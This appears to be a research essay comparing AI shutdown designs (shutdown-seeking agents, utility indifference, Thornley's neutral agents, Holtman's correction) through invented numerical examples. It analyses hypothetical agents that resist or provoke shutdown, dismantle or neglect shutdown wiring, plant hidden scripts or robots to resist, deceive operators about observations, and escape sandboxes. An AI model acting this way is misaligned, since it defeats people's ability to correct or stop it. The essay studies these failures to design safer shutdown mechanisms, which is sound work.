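- *Success ends the pursuit of the goal.* An agent that wants at least 1,000 paperclips can never be certain it has made enough, so it may go on making and checking them until it competes with people for resources. An agent that has shut down can't take any more precautions.
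- *Shutdown is a warning sign.* If the agent shuts down before finishing its work, people learn that it may have a capability they were worried about, and the agent is already off.

### Provoking people into pressing the button

Soares and colleagues rejected shutdown-seeking agents because they would manipulate people into shutting them down, for instance by behaving dangerously.

Suppose an agent loses 1 unit of utility for every timestep it stays on, and people will shut it down after it finishes a 100-timestep job. It can also try to reach the button on its own or misbehave until someone presses it. The figures below are invented.

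| Route to shutdown | Expected timesteps until shutdown |
| --- | --- |
| Do the job | 100 |
| Try to escape, with a 0.1% chance of success per timestep | 1,000 |
| Try to escape, with a 5% chance of success per timestep | 20 |
| Misbehave until the operator presses the button | 10 |
| Misbehave, then go through a slow shutdown lasting 200 timesteps | 210 |

The agent does the job only if every other way to get shut down takes longer. If its chance of escaping rises above 1% per timestep, it stops working and tries to escape, as the designers intended. But if the operator presses the button after 10 timesteps of misbehaviour, even an agent with no dangerous capabilities misbehaves instead of working.

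Goldstein and Robinson give the example of an agent that is meant to draw cute animals but draws disturbing pictures to get itself switched off. They argue that this failure is safe because the agent shuts down and engineers can improve the next version. They suggest improving it with a *slow shutdown*, in which people reduce the agent's computing power until it can no longer misbehave or hasten its shutdown, without fully switching it off. In the table, this makes misbehaving a slower route to shutdown than doing the job.

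A slow shutdown has to leave the agent too weak to cause trouble, but with enough computing power that it doesn't count itself as already shut down. People also have to stick to the procedure even when a fast shutdown would be safer. If an agent threatens to cut off a hospital's electricity unless the operator shuts it down now, the operator should probably press the button. An agent that expects this has a reason to make the threat, so a slow shutdown is a weak deterrent against the most serious threats. Goldstein and Robinson note that people who discover an attempt to disempower them can always let the agent shut down immediately. That would end the danger but also give the agent what it wanted.

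They argue that critics would have to show that no effective environment is possible, which would be hard. That is a fair reply to anyone who claims the idea can't work, but an engineer still has to build an environment that works. Learning from failures is reasonable when the first failure is an unpleasant picture, but not when it is sabotage, because the damage happens before anyone presses the button.

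### Precautions against a restart

Before it shuts down, a shutdown-seeking agent can take precautions against being restarted. Suppose it can press its button now, but thinks there is a 20% chance that people will restart it for another 1,000 timesteps. If it presses now, it expects to run for another 200 timesteps. If it first spends 50 timesteps deleting its backups, and this reduces the chance of a restart to 1%, it expects to run for only 60, so it deletes the backups first.

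If someone tries to press the button during those 50 timesteps, the agent has a reason to stop them. An agent that wants to stay off permanently can therefore resist a shutdown that looks temporary.

Goldstein and Robinson worry that an agent that wants only a temporary shutdown might first set up cyber defences so that people can't disable it permanently while it is off, especially if it has another goal to return to. They think an agent that wants permanent shutdown may be less inclined to do this. They also worry that an agent that considers every copy or similar version to be part of itself might try to destroy the world to make sure that all of it had shut down.

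They reply that elaborate preparations are risky for the agent too. If it tries to disempower people before it shuts down, those people may stop it from achieving its goal, so a straightforward attempt to shut down is more reliable. This is convincing when the agent doesn't expect a restart and can easily reach a working button. It is less convincing if people plan to restart the agent after each failure. Engineers could train a new version instead, but the agent might not distinguish that from a restart.

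Conitzer proposes making speed and minimal side effects part of the goal, but notes that designers would still struggle to specify these precisely. He adds that even an agent that expects no restart might delay its own shutdown to help similar AIs shut down, because helping them would be evidence that they will help it. Causal decision theory would not recommend this, since helping them doesn't cause its own shutdown, but evidential decision theory might. A goal of shutting down without help from other AIs might remove this reason to delay.

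A shutdown-seeking agent may also build other agents to finish its work sooner, and these may not want to shut down. Goldstein and Robinson expect it to make them shutdown-seeking too, because it will worry that they might learn the wrong goal. But it has reason to worry only about what they do before it shuts down, because once people have accepted the work and pressed the button, it has what it wanted.

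### Reaching the button without doing the work

The tripwire works only if a dangerous capability gives the agent a quick way to shut down. Conitzer suggests putting the agent inside two nested sandboxes, which are software enclosures that limit what it can do. The outer one is as strong as possible. The inner one is deliberately weak, and an agent that escapes it finds a simple, reliable shutdown button.

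Each capability that worries the designers should provide a way out of the inner sandbox. To detect unrestricted internet access, they can set up a website that triggers shutdown after a single visit. To detect skill at manipulating people, they can set puzzles about what people believe and want, and make solving them easier than manipulating someone. This test matters because a useful agent needs a way to communicate with people, and it could use that to manipulate them without leaving either sandbox.

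Conitzer gives an informal proof that people who use this method will never create a dangerous AI, and represents an AI by a list of its capabilities. The proof assumes that, for every dangerous list, there is a strictly lower one such that:

- an AI with at least the lower capabilities can leave the inner sandbox
- people will finish testing an AI between the two levels before they try a more powerful one
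- that AI will leave immediately and press the button
- people will then stop creating stronger AIs.

If people did create a dangerous AI, they would already have tested a weaker one that shut itself down, and would have stopped there, which contradicts the assumption that they created the dangerous one. Conitzer calls the argument's premises rather strong and uses them to show how much could go wrong. Designers could overlook a dangerous capability, and a new model could be so much more capable than the last that nobody gets a warning.

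The last assumption is also hard to combine with learning from failures. Goldstein and Robinson treat an early shutdown as a reason to improve the environment and try again. Conitzer would allow a restart if people have studied the shutdown and have good reason to proceed, but warns that they may just keep strengthening the inner sandbox until the agent works. Each time they strengthen it, an agent needs more dangerous capabilities to shut itself down.

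An early shutdown can also be harmful in itself. Conitzer imagines people coming to depend on an agent that eventually finds a way to shut itself down. If the agent learned how from a newly published discovery, older models might use it to shut down too, so people couldn't fall back on them. He therefore recommends puzzles that an agent either solves immediately or never solves.

### If the agent learns the goal imperfectly

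An agent trained to press a shutdown button may come to value pressing it for its own sake. Goldstein and Robinson point out that it would then have a reason to disconnect the button from the shutdown mechanism, so that it could keep pressing. An agent that learned to value the number of shutdowns would want people to restart it. Goldstein and Robinson suggest building the goal more deeply into the learning process, perhaps with the negative rewards that Martin and colleagues studied.

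*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes another way training could go wrong. An agent trained to seek shutdown has reason to take steps towards it. If the agent starts to value those steps for their own sake, it may avoid shutdown so that it can keep taking them. For example, if it loses 1 unit of utility per timestep but gains 1.1 from each step towards shutdown, it gains a net 0.1 by staying on for another timestep and taking another step.

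The agent may also have other instructions. Conitzer gives the example of a language model that has learned to complete every objective it receives. If the model is told to shut down quickly and, failing that, to do a task, it might delay shutdown until it has finished the task as well as possible, even if that means making major changes in the world.

Imperfect training can fail with POST too. If an agent learns to prefer some trajectory lengths over others, it may give something up to influence the button. But POST training doesn't teach the agent to value shutdown or a button, so the agent is less likely to start valuing a step towards shutdown. A shutdown-seeking agent needs a strong preference about shutdown, and a mistake in what it learns to value can reverse its behaviour.

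### A neutral agent's reasons to leave the button alone

Thornley's condition *Seeking Shutdown is Costly*, or SeSIC, is the counterpart of ReSIC for attempts to get the button pressed. When it holds, a neutral agent that satisfies Maximality never seeks shutdown. Thornley expects it to hold in almost all situations, because seeking shutdown uses up resources just as resisting it does.

The agent may still provoke a shutdown by accident. In Thornley's *Work or Steal* example, an agent wants more money in its user's account. Working earns $1 at the first timestep and leads to an early shutdown with probability 0.01. Stealing earns $2 but raises that probability to 0.99. If the agent stays on, it earns another $100 either way.

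A neutral agent steals because stealing yields $2 rather than $1 in a short life and $102 rather than $101 in a long one. The user can expect $100 if the agent works but only $3 if it steals. Thornley replies that people can shut the agent down and retrain it to avoid illegal actions. If stealing is then worth 0 at the first timestep instead of 2, the agent prefers working in both the short life and the long one.

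The threat of shutdown would deter an ordinary agent from stealing. It has no effect on a neutral agent, and it gives a shutdown-seeking agent a reason to steal. If people stopped shutting agents down for theft, the shutdown-seeking agent would lose that reason, but the neutral agent would still steal for the extra dollar.

| | Shutdown-seeking agent | Neutral POST-agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reason to cause a press | Strong, and it may misbehave if that is faster than working | None where SeSIC is true, though it may provoke a press by accident |
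| Reason to prevent a press | Possible if it expects people to restart it | None where ReSIC is true |
| Human control of access | Necessary, since it stops working if it can reach the button | Not needed to keep it working where SeSIC is true |
| Goal learned imperfectly | It may press without shutting down, or stay on | It may sacrifice something to influence the button |
| Reason to do good work | To get people to grant shutdown | Its preferences among trajectories of the same length |

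### Usefulness

An agent that works only so that people will shut it down doesn't care about the work itself. It only needs people to accept the result, so it may do a poor job if they won't notice until it has shut down. People could delay shutdown until they had checked the work, but the longer they took, the more reason the agent would have to escape or misbehave. A POST-agent can care about doing the work well, provided its preferences among trajectories of the same length match what its user wants.

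A shutdown-seeking agent may also spend its time looking for ways to get shut down. If shutdown has lexical priority over its secondary goal, it will choose even a tiny chance of shutdown over useful work. Conitzer thinks designers could arrange things so that the agent soon does better by giving up the search and working.

A result from Martin and colleagues offers some support. An AIXI agent never observes its own death, so each time it survives a risk, it becomes more confident that the risk wasn't real. Suppose such an agent starts with even odds that a button never works or that each press has a 10% chance of shutting it down. After 22 failed presses, it considers the first possibility about ten times as likely as the second. But those failures don't rule out shutdown methods it hasn't tried, so a clever agent may keep finding new ones.

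Conitzer worries that companies might reject the design just to avoid this small waste of effort. Goldstein and Robinson call such losses a *safety tax*, and suggest testing a development process on shutdown-seeking agents before using it to build agents with other goals for general use. The deployed agents would then avoid these losses, but they would no longer shut themselves down when they became dangerous.

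## Whether each design keeps the shutdown mechanism working

A shutdown button can fail even if nobody attacks it. Its wire may corrode while the agent does nothing, or the agent may ignore the signal. To keep the mechanism working, an agent must not attack it, must prevent it from decaying, and must stop when the signal arrives. The theorems about manipulating the button cover only attacks. Soares and colleagues also count a tendency to repair broken safety measures, or at least to report them, as part of corrigibility. Thornley's three-part shutdown problem doesn't require repairs.

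### Machinery that can't stop

Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that is starting a construction project and will write the software for its heavy machinery. The agent could make the machinery halt safely when someone presses the shutdown button. They prove that a utility-indifference agent won't do this if it takes even a little time or computing power away from its ordinary work, however heavily its shutdown utility function penalizes machinery that keeps running.

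The correction term is responsible, as these invented figures show.

| Software | Work if nobody presses | Shutdown utility if someone does | Correction | Total after a press |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Halts on command | 10 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Can't halt | 10.01 | −1,000 | 1,010.01 | 10.01 |

The correction cancels the loss of shutdown utility, but the agent still gets the extra 0.01 from ordinary work. It therefore prefers machinery that can't halt, even if it is sure that someone will press the button.

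Soares and colleagues consider this fault hard to fix because it follows from requiring the agent to act exactly like an ordinary worker until the button is pressed, and an ordinary worker with no interest in shutdown would also take the 0.01. They note that Armstrong's own version of utility indifference avoids the fault but makes the agent take bad gambles.

### Holtman's reply

Holtman argues that the result depends partly on how the 2015 model represents the agent. In that model, the utility function is outside the world, where nothing can damage it, so the agent has no reason to protect it. He puts the reward function inside his simulated car factory, where the agent can rewrite it. The agent then avoids any change to its post-press rewards that could affect what it builds after the press. It is indifferent to raising the reward for a petrol car from −2 to 0.5, because an electric car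 would still earn 1, but it won't raise the reward to 1 or more.

Holtman says the mechanism is difficult to explain informally, but an invented example gives the rough idea. His correction subtracts the reward that an agent with intact post-press rewards would earn after the press. Suppose that reward is 8. If the agent has damaged its own post-press rewards and its behavior therefore earns only 3, the correction still subtracts 8, leaving the agent 5 worse off. If the agent's rewards are intact but it has lost a machine it needs, an agent with intact rewards in the same situation would also earn only 3, so the correction subtracts 3 and the agent loses nothing.

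The agent therefore has a reason to protect its instructions for responding to a press, but no reason to protect the equipment it needs to carry them out. In one simulation, a physical process will disable electric car production at timestep 10 unless the agent gives up one petrol car at timestep 3 to stop it. The agent keeps the car, and once it can no longer build electric cars, it stands idle.

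The protection for the instructions also has limits. In another simulation, a visitor offers the agent free petrol cars if it deletes its correction term. The agent refuses four cars but accepts six, and then lobbies to delay the button press. When Holtman added a penalty of 10,000 for any change to the reward function, the agent held out until the bribe reached 5,006 cars. He warns that a very large penalty could make an agent build elaborate defences against giant meteorites, or hand over two cars to anyone who makes a barely credible threat to alter its rewards.

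### A loose wire

Thornley claims that POST-agents do better than the agents in Armstrong's and Holtman's proposals. Those agents behave as if they were certain not to be shut down, he argues, so they have no incentive to preserve their ability to respond to shutdown commands. A neutral agent does give weight to how things go if it is shut down early, but that is different from caring whether the shutdown button works.

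Two calculations that are not in Thornley's paper test the claim. In the first, the wire from the button has come loose, and people want to shut the agent down. The agent can repair the wire by giving up one paperclip. If it doesn't, it has a 0.1 probability of a short life in which it makes one paperclip and a 0.9 probability of a long life in which it makes three. If it repairs the wire, it has a 0.9 probability of a short life in which it makes none and a 0.1 probability of a long life in which it makes two.

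In the second calculation, the wire works, but the agent can dismantle it and use the metal to make an extra tenth of a paperclip at either length.

| Action | Paperclips at length 1 | Paperclips at length 2 | Sum | Probability of the short life |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leave the wire loose | 1 | 3 | 4 | 0.1 |
| Repair it | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0.9 |
| Keep a working wire | 1 | 3 | 4 | 0.9 |
| Dismantle it | 1.1 | 3.1 | 4.2 | 0.1 |

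A neutral agent leaves the loose wire alone, because repairing it makes the agent worse off at both lengths. The paperclip figures are the same as in Thornley's choice between Allow and Resist. Only the probabilities are swapped, and a neutral agent ignores them. It won't give up a paperclip to make shutdown possible again, just as it won't give one up to make shutdown less likely. If the repair required no sacrifice, the agent would choose at random whether to make it.

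Neutrality also implies that the agent would dismantle the working wire to gain a thousandth of a paperclip, however much this reduced the chance of shutdown, as long as both lengths remained possible. This obstruction is accidental, since the agent would treat any other piece of wire the same way.

A utility-indifference agent makes the same two choices. It considers only what happens if no signal arrives at timestep 2, so it compares 3 with 2 when the wire is loose and 3 with 3.1 when the wire works. In these examples, the neutral agent is no better than the utility-indifference agent at keeping the button connected.

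### What is left of the advantage

The designs do differ when the mechanism affects how much the agent loses in a shutdown, rather than how likely shutdown is. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an agent makes money for its user and can give up $1 to write software that halts its machinery in a shutdown. Without this software, a shutdown causes $20 of damage. A utility-indifference agent won't give up the dollar. The software leaves the user $19 better off in a life with an early shutdown, and $1 worse off in a longer life without this risk. Neutrality doesn't settle the choice, but a neutral+ agent with equal weights writes the software, because the $19 gain is larger than the $1 loss.

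This advantage depends on the weights. If short lives have a weight of 0.01 and long lives 0.99, the neutral+ agent skips the software too. To avoid this, it needs a weight above 0.05 on short lives, but engineers may want a lower weight so that the agent makes sensible long-term investments.

It also depends on the agent caring about damage that happens after it shuts down. In *Incomplete Preferences as a Solution*, Thornley suggests training agents not to care about that period, so that they have little reason to build successors that resist shutdown. An agent with that training would still save its results early, since an early backup is useful even if the agent runs only briefly. But it would have no reason to prevent $20 of damage that its machinery does after the shutdown.

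### When a shutdown-seeking agent repairs the button

A shutdown-seeking agent has a reason to repair a broken shutdown button, since it needs the button to reach its goal, but it has to decide whether the repair is worth the time.

Suppose people will press the button when the agent finishes its job, and the agent loses 1 unit of utility for each timestep it stays on. If the wire fails, people will need 50 timesteps to fix it, but the agent can fix it now in 5. With these invented numbers, the agent repairs the wire if the chance of failure is above 10%. Below that, the repair takes longer than the delay it is expected to prevent.

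The agent also leaves the wire broken if that gets it shut down sooner. For example, if an operator would cut the power at once on discovering that the button doesn't work, the agent would report the fault but not repair it.

The agent also has no reason to maintain the barriers that keep it from the button. If the lock on the safe rusts through, the agent can press the button without finishing its work. So people have to maintain the lock themselves, though they can expect the agent to help maintain the wire.

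### Receiving the signal and obeying it

A working wire delivers the shutdown signal, but whether a POST-agent then stops depends partly on what counts as shutdown in the definition of trajectory length.

Thornley suggests defining shutdown as the receipt of a specific signal, with "never received" as one of the possible lengths, so that the agent isn't careless about other ways of being put out of action. In his example, a robot that collects rubbish can cross a busy road or wait for it to clear. If it crosses, it is equally likely to earn 4 units of utility or be hit and earn 0. If it waits, it earns 3. The signal will arrive at timestep 5 either way, so both options have the same length, and the robot waits because 3 is more than the 2 it expects from crossing.

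If being hit counted as shutdown, a neutral robot would cross, because waiting would mean giving up a unit of utility in the long life just to make the short life less likely.

The signal definition solves that problem, but it doesn't make the agent stop. Suppose a paperclip-maker receives the signal and could still make five more paperclips. Its trajectory length is now fixed, so stopping and continuing lead to trajectories of the same length, and POST allows a preference between them. If the agent counts the five paperclips, it prefers to continue. If it counts only what it made before the signal, it is indifferent and chooses at random. To make it stop reliably, engineers have to train a preference for stopping in addition to training for POST.

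Engineers could instead build hardware that switches the agent off as soon as the signal arrives, like the button Thornley's essay describes. The agent then doesn't need to prefer stopping, but it still matters whether it values work done after the signal. Suppose it can bypass the hardware in advance by giving up a tenth of a paperclip, which would let it make five paperclips after a signal. If it values those five, the bypass gains it 4.9 in a life with a signal and loses it 0.1 in a life without one, so a neutral+ agent with equal weights installs the bypass. If it doesn't value them, it loses 0.1 either way and leaves the hardware alone. Engineers who rely on hardware therefore still have to teach the agent to place no value on work after the signal.

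From the start, utility indifference includes a preference for stopping, which is part of the agent's shutdown utility function. That function is hard to write. Soares and colleagues ask what an agent should do if it gets the shutdown signal while putting up a building. Halting every machine at once could endanger people nearby, but dismantling the site safely might require parts of the agent to keep running for days.

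A shutdown-seeking agent stops as long as it has learned to value being off, and not just the arrival of the signal.

### Making maintenance part of the job

The obvious remedy for decay is to make the agent value a working button. Thornley expects that engineers will have to train this as a goal in its own right, and argues that it would be easier to train into a POST-agent than into an agent that maximizes money. Both agents have a reason to resist learning the goal, because repairs use resources, but the money-maximizer also has a second reason, because a working button may get it shut down sooner.

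In the loose-wire example, suppose the agent values a working wire at *m* paperclips at every length. Neutrality requires the agent to repair the wire if *m* is above 1, which makes up for the paperclip it gives up. An agent that maximizes its expected total repairs the wire only if *m* is above 2.6, because it also expects to lose 1.6 paperclips through earlier shutdown. For a utility-indifference agent the threshold is also 1, so Thornley's argument shows an advantage over ordinary maximizers but not over utility indifference.

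The value has to apply at every length, including "never received". Otherwise, repairing the wire is still worse at some length, so Neutrality doesn't require the agent to repair it.

Thornley also considers an agent that has learned the goal imperfectly. Fixing the button requires connecting ten wires, but connecting nine is enough to satisfy the agent. A money-maximizer has a strong incentive to stop at nine, since the button then stays broken. A POST-agent has no such incentive, provided both jobs use the same resources. But connecting nine wires would normally use fewer resources than connecting ten. If connecting each wire takes as much effort as making a tenth of a paperclip, Neutrality requires the agent to leave the last one unconnected.

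Holtman gives his agent a similar goal by imposing a penalty of 10,000 whenever its expected reward after a press would fall below 5. With this penalty, the agent in the simulation with the failing electric car line gives up one petrol car at timestep 3 to save the line. The penalty also applies in the imagined future that the correction uses, so it gives the agent no reason to lobby about the timing of the press. It protects only a minimum level of performance, and only what the post-press rewards measure. Still, it repairs much of the fault that Soares and colleagues found. Thornley's comparison with Holtman's proposal omits the penalty.

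Any design faces the problem of how much maintenance to require. If *m* is 2, the agent will still dismantle the wire when the metal is worth 3 paperclips. Soares and colleagues warn that if the agent must preserve the button no matter what it has to give up, it may spend valuable resources repeatedly checking that it can shut down.

A maintenance goal also assumes that part of alignment has already succeeded. Engineers have to specify what a working button is and get the agent to care enough about keeping it working. That requires a preference among trajectories of the same length, and shutdown is meant to let people correct mistakes in those preferences. If the mistake is that the agent doesn't value its button, the button may have stopped working by the time people need it.

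People can rely less on the agent's values by maintaining the shutdown mechanism themselves or by using one that fails safely. Holtman's signed permission messages fail safely if the agent treats a missing message as a press of the shutdown button, because the agent then shuts down when the link carrying the messages breaks. For a neutral agent, repairing the link is the same as choosing Resist, so it lets the link fail, and people have to repair it if they want the agent to keep working. A shutdown-seeking agent would cut the link immediately.

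The component that checks for messages still needs protection. Holtman places it inside the agent's computing core and relies on the agent's incentive to protect its reward function. A neutral agent has no such incentive, and would delete the component if doing so freed even a little computing power for making paperclips.

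## How each design manages the news about shutdown

An agent that doesn't care how likely its shutdown is may still gain by choosing the circumstances in which it happens. Managing the news means arranging in advance for shutdown to follow bad news, or for survival to follow good news. Soares and colleagues found this incentive in utility indifference, and Thornley concedes that Neutrality+ creates it too.

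### A coin and a tiny arm

In Soares and colleagues' example, a utility-indifference agent gets 10 units of utility from ordinary work if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. The agent can watch the coin, or it can build a tiny arm that presses the shutdown button if the coin lands tails.

Because of the correction term, the agent values each action at the ordinary utility it expects *given that* nothing presses the button. Only watching is therefore worth 0.5 × 10 = 5. If the agent builds the arm, the button stays unpressed only after heads, so building it is worth 10. After tails, the arm presses the button and the agent receives 10 in compensation, although it would have got nothing by staying on.

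The agent acts as if a commitment to shut down after tails made tails less likely. This can happen however unlikely the good outcome is. Suppose the agent can choose between 900 units for certain and a one-in-a-million chance of 1,000. If an arm will press the shutdown button whenever the gamble fails, the agent values the gamble at 1,000 units and takes it.

The same incentive also leads the agent to remove an arm that someone has already installed to press the button after heads, since leaving it in place is worth 0 and removing it is worth 5. Soares and colleagues point out that if people tend to shut the agent down after something it considers very good news, it likewise has a reason to modify the people. For an agent that wants only paperclips, taking control of a steelworks is very good news, and the agent's operators would badly want a working button at that moment.

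An agent that can't reach its own shutdown button may commit to doing something destructive whenever its work goes badly, so that people press the button for it.

### Changing how the agent is compensated

With the counterfactual correction described earlier, the agent's compensation after tails is 0, so building the arm is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, the same as watching. If building the arm takes any effort, the agent won't build it.

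Armstrong and O'Rourke's reward for a seamless transition works this way, because they calculate the compensation from the agent's actual history, up to and including the switch. Even if the agent hasn't seen the coin by then, it knows from the arm's movement that the coin landed tails. Their definition fixes the time of the switch, though, so engineers would have to adapt it to a button that people can press at any time, as Holtman did in his car factory.

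Their causal counterfactual also blocks the tiny arm, but it needs stronger assumptions about the situation. The agent's reward depends on two stand-in events, one for a press and one for no press. The agent must be unable to influence either event, and each event must be statistically independent of the reward attached to it. The arm would work only if the stand-in for "no press" were more likely after heads than after tails, and the independence condition rules this out.

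A further condition limits when engineers can use this method. Each stand-in can be no more probable than the event it represents would be under the agent policy that makes that event least likely, and the two stand-ins can't both have probability zero. If an agent could reliably prevent a press and also reliably cause one, both limits would be zero and engineers would have no usable stand-ins. In the wristband example, the random check on 1% of attendees provides the stand-ins. With a shutdown button, some similar part of the decision would have to stay outside the agent's control.

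### A coin and a robot

Thornley adapts the example to a neutral agent that makes money for its user. The agent earns $1 at each of the first two timesteps and observes a coin toss at timestep 1. If the coin lands heads, the agent earns nothing at timestep 3 and shuts down at timestep 4. If it lands tails, people will probably shut the agent down at timestep 3. If they don't, the agent earns $3 at that timestep and shuts down at timestep 4.

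Before the toss, the agent can build a robot that will resist shutdown on its behalf if the coin lands tails. (Thornley's text has the robot act on heads, but his probabilities only make sense if it acts on tails.)

| | Don't Interfere | Build Robot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Heads: ⟨1, 1, 0, shutdown⟩ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Tails, early shutdown: ⟨1, 1, shutdown⟩ | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Tails, no early shutdown: ⟨1, 1, 3, shutdown⟩ | 0.1 | 0.4 |
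| Expected dollars at length 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Expected dollars at length 3 | (0.5 × 2 + 0.1 × 5) / 0.6 = 2.5 | (0.5 × 2 + 0.4 × 5) / 0.9 ≈ 3.33 |

The robot makes the agent better off at length 3 and no worse off at length 2, so Neutrality requires the agent to build it. The agent cares that the robot adds good long lives to the mixture and so raises their average, not that it makes a long life more likely. This is how neutral agents violate independence.

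Now suppose the agent can't build anything before the toss. The coin lands tails, one timestep passes, and the agent gets a chance to resist by giving up $1:

- If it doesn't resist, it gets ⟨1, shutdown⟩ with probability 0.8 and ⟨1, 3, shutdown⟩ with probability 0.2.
- If it resists, it gets ⟨0, shutdown⟩ with probability 0.2 and ⟨0, 3, shutdown⟩ with probability 0.8.

A neutral agent doesn't resist, because not resisting gives it $1 instead of nothing in the short life and $4 instead of $3 in the long one. The coin has landed tails, so the long lives that follow heads are no longer possible, and resisting can't improve the mixture. If the coin had landed heads, there would have been no early shutdown to resist.

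So the agent manages the news only if it can commit itself, or something it controls, to an action it will be unwilling to take once it knows the result. It can do this with a robot, or by sticking to a plan, which is Thornley's defence against money pumps.

### What the robot is worth to each agent

The designs differ in how much they would give up for the robot. This comparison, which is not in Thornley's paper, assumes that, however long the agent lives, the robot costs *c* dollars at timestep 1 and a dollar is worth one unit of utility. For the utility-indifference agent, shutdown at timestep 3 counts as a button press and shutdown at timestep 4 counts as the ordinary end of the job.

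A neutral+ agent that weights the two lengths equally builds the robot if

(2 − *c*) + (3.33 − *c*) > 2 + 2.5,

which means that *c* is below about $0.42. A utility-indifference agent with the original correction counts only the unpressed cases. It builds if 3.33 − *c* > 2.5, so its limit is about $0.83.

| Agent | Builds the robot if it costs less than |
| --- | --- |
| Maximizes the user's expected balance | $0.90 |
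| Utility indifference, original correction | $0.833 |
| Neutral+, weight 0.01 for the short life and 0.99 for the long one | $0.825 |
| Neutral+, equal weights | $0.417 |
| Utility indifference, counterfactual correction | Never builds if the robot costs anything |

The neutral+ agent with equal weights has half the limit of the utility-indifference agent because it counts the loss at both lengths of life and the gain at only one. If engineers reduce the weight on short lives to encourage long-term investment, nearly all of this advantage disappears.

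The limits also rise with the stakes. With equal weights, the neutral+ agent will pay up to about 14% of what it could earn at timestep 3 after tails. If it could earn $3,000 instead of $3, it will pay up to about $417. This safeguard is much weaker than the one after the toss, when a cost of one cent stops the agent from resisting, whatever the stakes.

### What people get to see

The agent could also deceive people instead of using a robot to fight them off. Suppose people look at the coin before they decide whether to press the button, and the agent writes a program in advance that shows them heads whenever the coin lands tails. If this cuts the chance of early shutdown after tails from 0.8 to 0.2, the figures are the same as for the robot, so a neutral agent has the same reason to set up the program. Once the agent has seen the coin, it won't give up even a cent to deceive anyone, but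 the program is already running by then.

Utility-indifference agents have this reason too, and also a reason to exaggerate bad news so that people are more likely to press the button. In the earlier example of a risky project, the agent valued the project at 9.2 because people usually pressed the button when it was going badly. If alarming reports raise the probability that they do so from 0.9 to 0.99, the value rises to about 9.9. This distortion is mild when the agent and its user agree about what counts as bad news, since people would usually have stopped the project anyway. When they disagree, the agent hides successes that ought to worry people and draws attention to failures that don't matter.

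A shutdown-seeking agent responds to the coin differently because early shutdown serves its main goal. It expects to live for 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 3 = 2.6 timesteps without the robot and 2.9 with it, so it turns the robot down even if it is free. It would rather tell people that the coin landed tails, however it actually landed. If they believe it, the chance of early shutdown rises from 0.4 to 0.8, and the agent's expected lifetime falls to 2.2 timesteps. It doesn't need to commit to the lie in advance, since it is just as willing to lie after the toss as before.

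The lie gets the agent switched off, but it weakens the warning that Goldstein and Robinson hope to get from an early shutdown. People may spend months fixing a fault the agent never had, and next time they may discount a real warning.

### When commitments are cheap

Thornley doubts that managing the news will cause much trouble in practice, mainly because commitments use up resources. At his price of $1 for the robot, a neutral+ agent with equal weights doesn't build it, because the sum is 3.33, which is less than 4.5. His doubt is reasonable for robots, but an agent that writes software can schedule a script in seconds. If the commitment costs one cent, the sum is 5.31, so the agent makes it.

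The agent needs something that will act against its later preferences. A simple script will do, because it runs as written. It can delay a report or start a backup server, though determined engineers would probably defeat it. A copy of the agent wouldn't work, because it would also refuse to give anything up to resist shutdown after the coin lands tails.

Thornley also argues that commitments to resist shutdown will be overt, for the same reason that resistance itself will be. He compares a covert robot that costs $1 with an overt one that costs $0.50 but will almost certainly get the agent shut down at once.

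| | Covert robot | Overt robot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Immediate shutdown | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Heads, long life | 0.495, earning $1 | 0.005, earning $1.50 |
| Tails, early shutdown | 0.099, earning $1 | 0.001, earning $1.50 |
| Tails, long life | 0.396, earning $4 | 0.004, earning $4.50 |
| Expected dollars at lengths 0, 2 and 3 | 0, 1 and 2.33 | 0, 1.5 and 2.83 |

The overt robot is better at lengths 2 and 3 and equally good at length 0, so Neutrality requires the agent to prefer it, despite the 99% chance of immediate shutdown. (At these prices, a neutral+ agent with equal weights would build neither, since even $0.50 is above its limit of $0.42. The same reasoning holds at lower prices.)

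Hiding a program may take no extra effort. Nobody reads most of the scripts in a large codebase, so a program can go unnoticed unless someone is looking for it. The argument for overtness therefore depends on monitoring good enough to make hiding take considerable effort.

It also depends on what people do when they find the robot. In Thornley's example they shut the agent down, which the agent doesn't mind. Suppose they instead delete the program and let the agent keep running. Suppose also that an open program costs $0.10 and people delete it 99% of the time, while a hidden one costs $0.20 and they delete it 1% of the time. With these invented figures, the sums for an equally weighted neutral+ agent are about 4.31 for the open program, 4.93 for the hidden one and 4.5 for neither, so it hides the program. People who find such a program should therefore shut the agent down instead of just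 deleting the program.

### Shutting down after all but the best news

If commitments take few resources and are easy to hide, Thornley replies, as he did about money pumps, that the agent will probably arrange to shut itself down after all but the very best news. The coin example supports this claim. The agent could build a device that presses the button at timestep 3 after heads, instead of a robot that resists after tails. Every long life then follows tails and earns $5, so the sum is 2 + 5 = 7, compared with 5.33 for the robot. The user loses nothing, because the agent would have earned nothing at timestep 3 after heads.

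Once the device is in place, the robot adds nothing unless the device can fail. If it fails 1% of the time, the robot is worth about five cents to an equally weighted neutral+ agent. That fits Thornley's claim that the agent has little to gain by also committing to resist, but an agent that can write scripts for a cent each would still write both.

The tiny arm shows why the agent would want to keep running only after the very best news. Suppose the 10 units for heads arrive before any shutdown, and without the arm a press is equally likely after heads and tails. An arm that presses only after tails raises the average value of the long life from 5 to 10 but lowers that of the short life from 5 to 0, so an equally weighted neutral+ agent gains nothing. The agent does gain from an arm that also presses four times in five after heads, because the long life is still worth 10 and the short life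 is worth about 4.4. A utility-indifference agent gains from either arm because it ignores the value of the short life.

A commitment like this can also leave useful work undone. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of landing a $1,000 contract and otherwise does $10 of routine work. If it shuts down before doing the routine work, its user loses $9.90 on average.

Thornley adds that an agent that does commit to resisting after the best news will resist only as often as it gets such news. That keeps resistance rare, but if the agent has the wrong goals, the best news might be that it has gained a great deal of money or power. The agent would then resist mostly when people most need the button to work.

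### Making commitments expensive

People can make it harder for an agent to commit itself by requiring approval for scheduled jobs, restricting which programs the agent may start, and deleting any that keep running after their task is done. Thornley is right that every such obstacle counts against managing the news, but the obstacles have to grow with the amount the agent stands to gain. A fixed fee of $1 is enough when the agent stands to earn $3 after tails, but far too little when it stands to earn $3,000.

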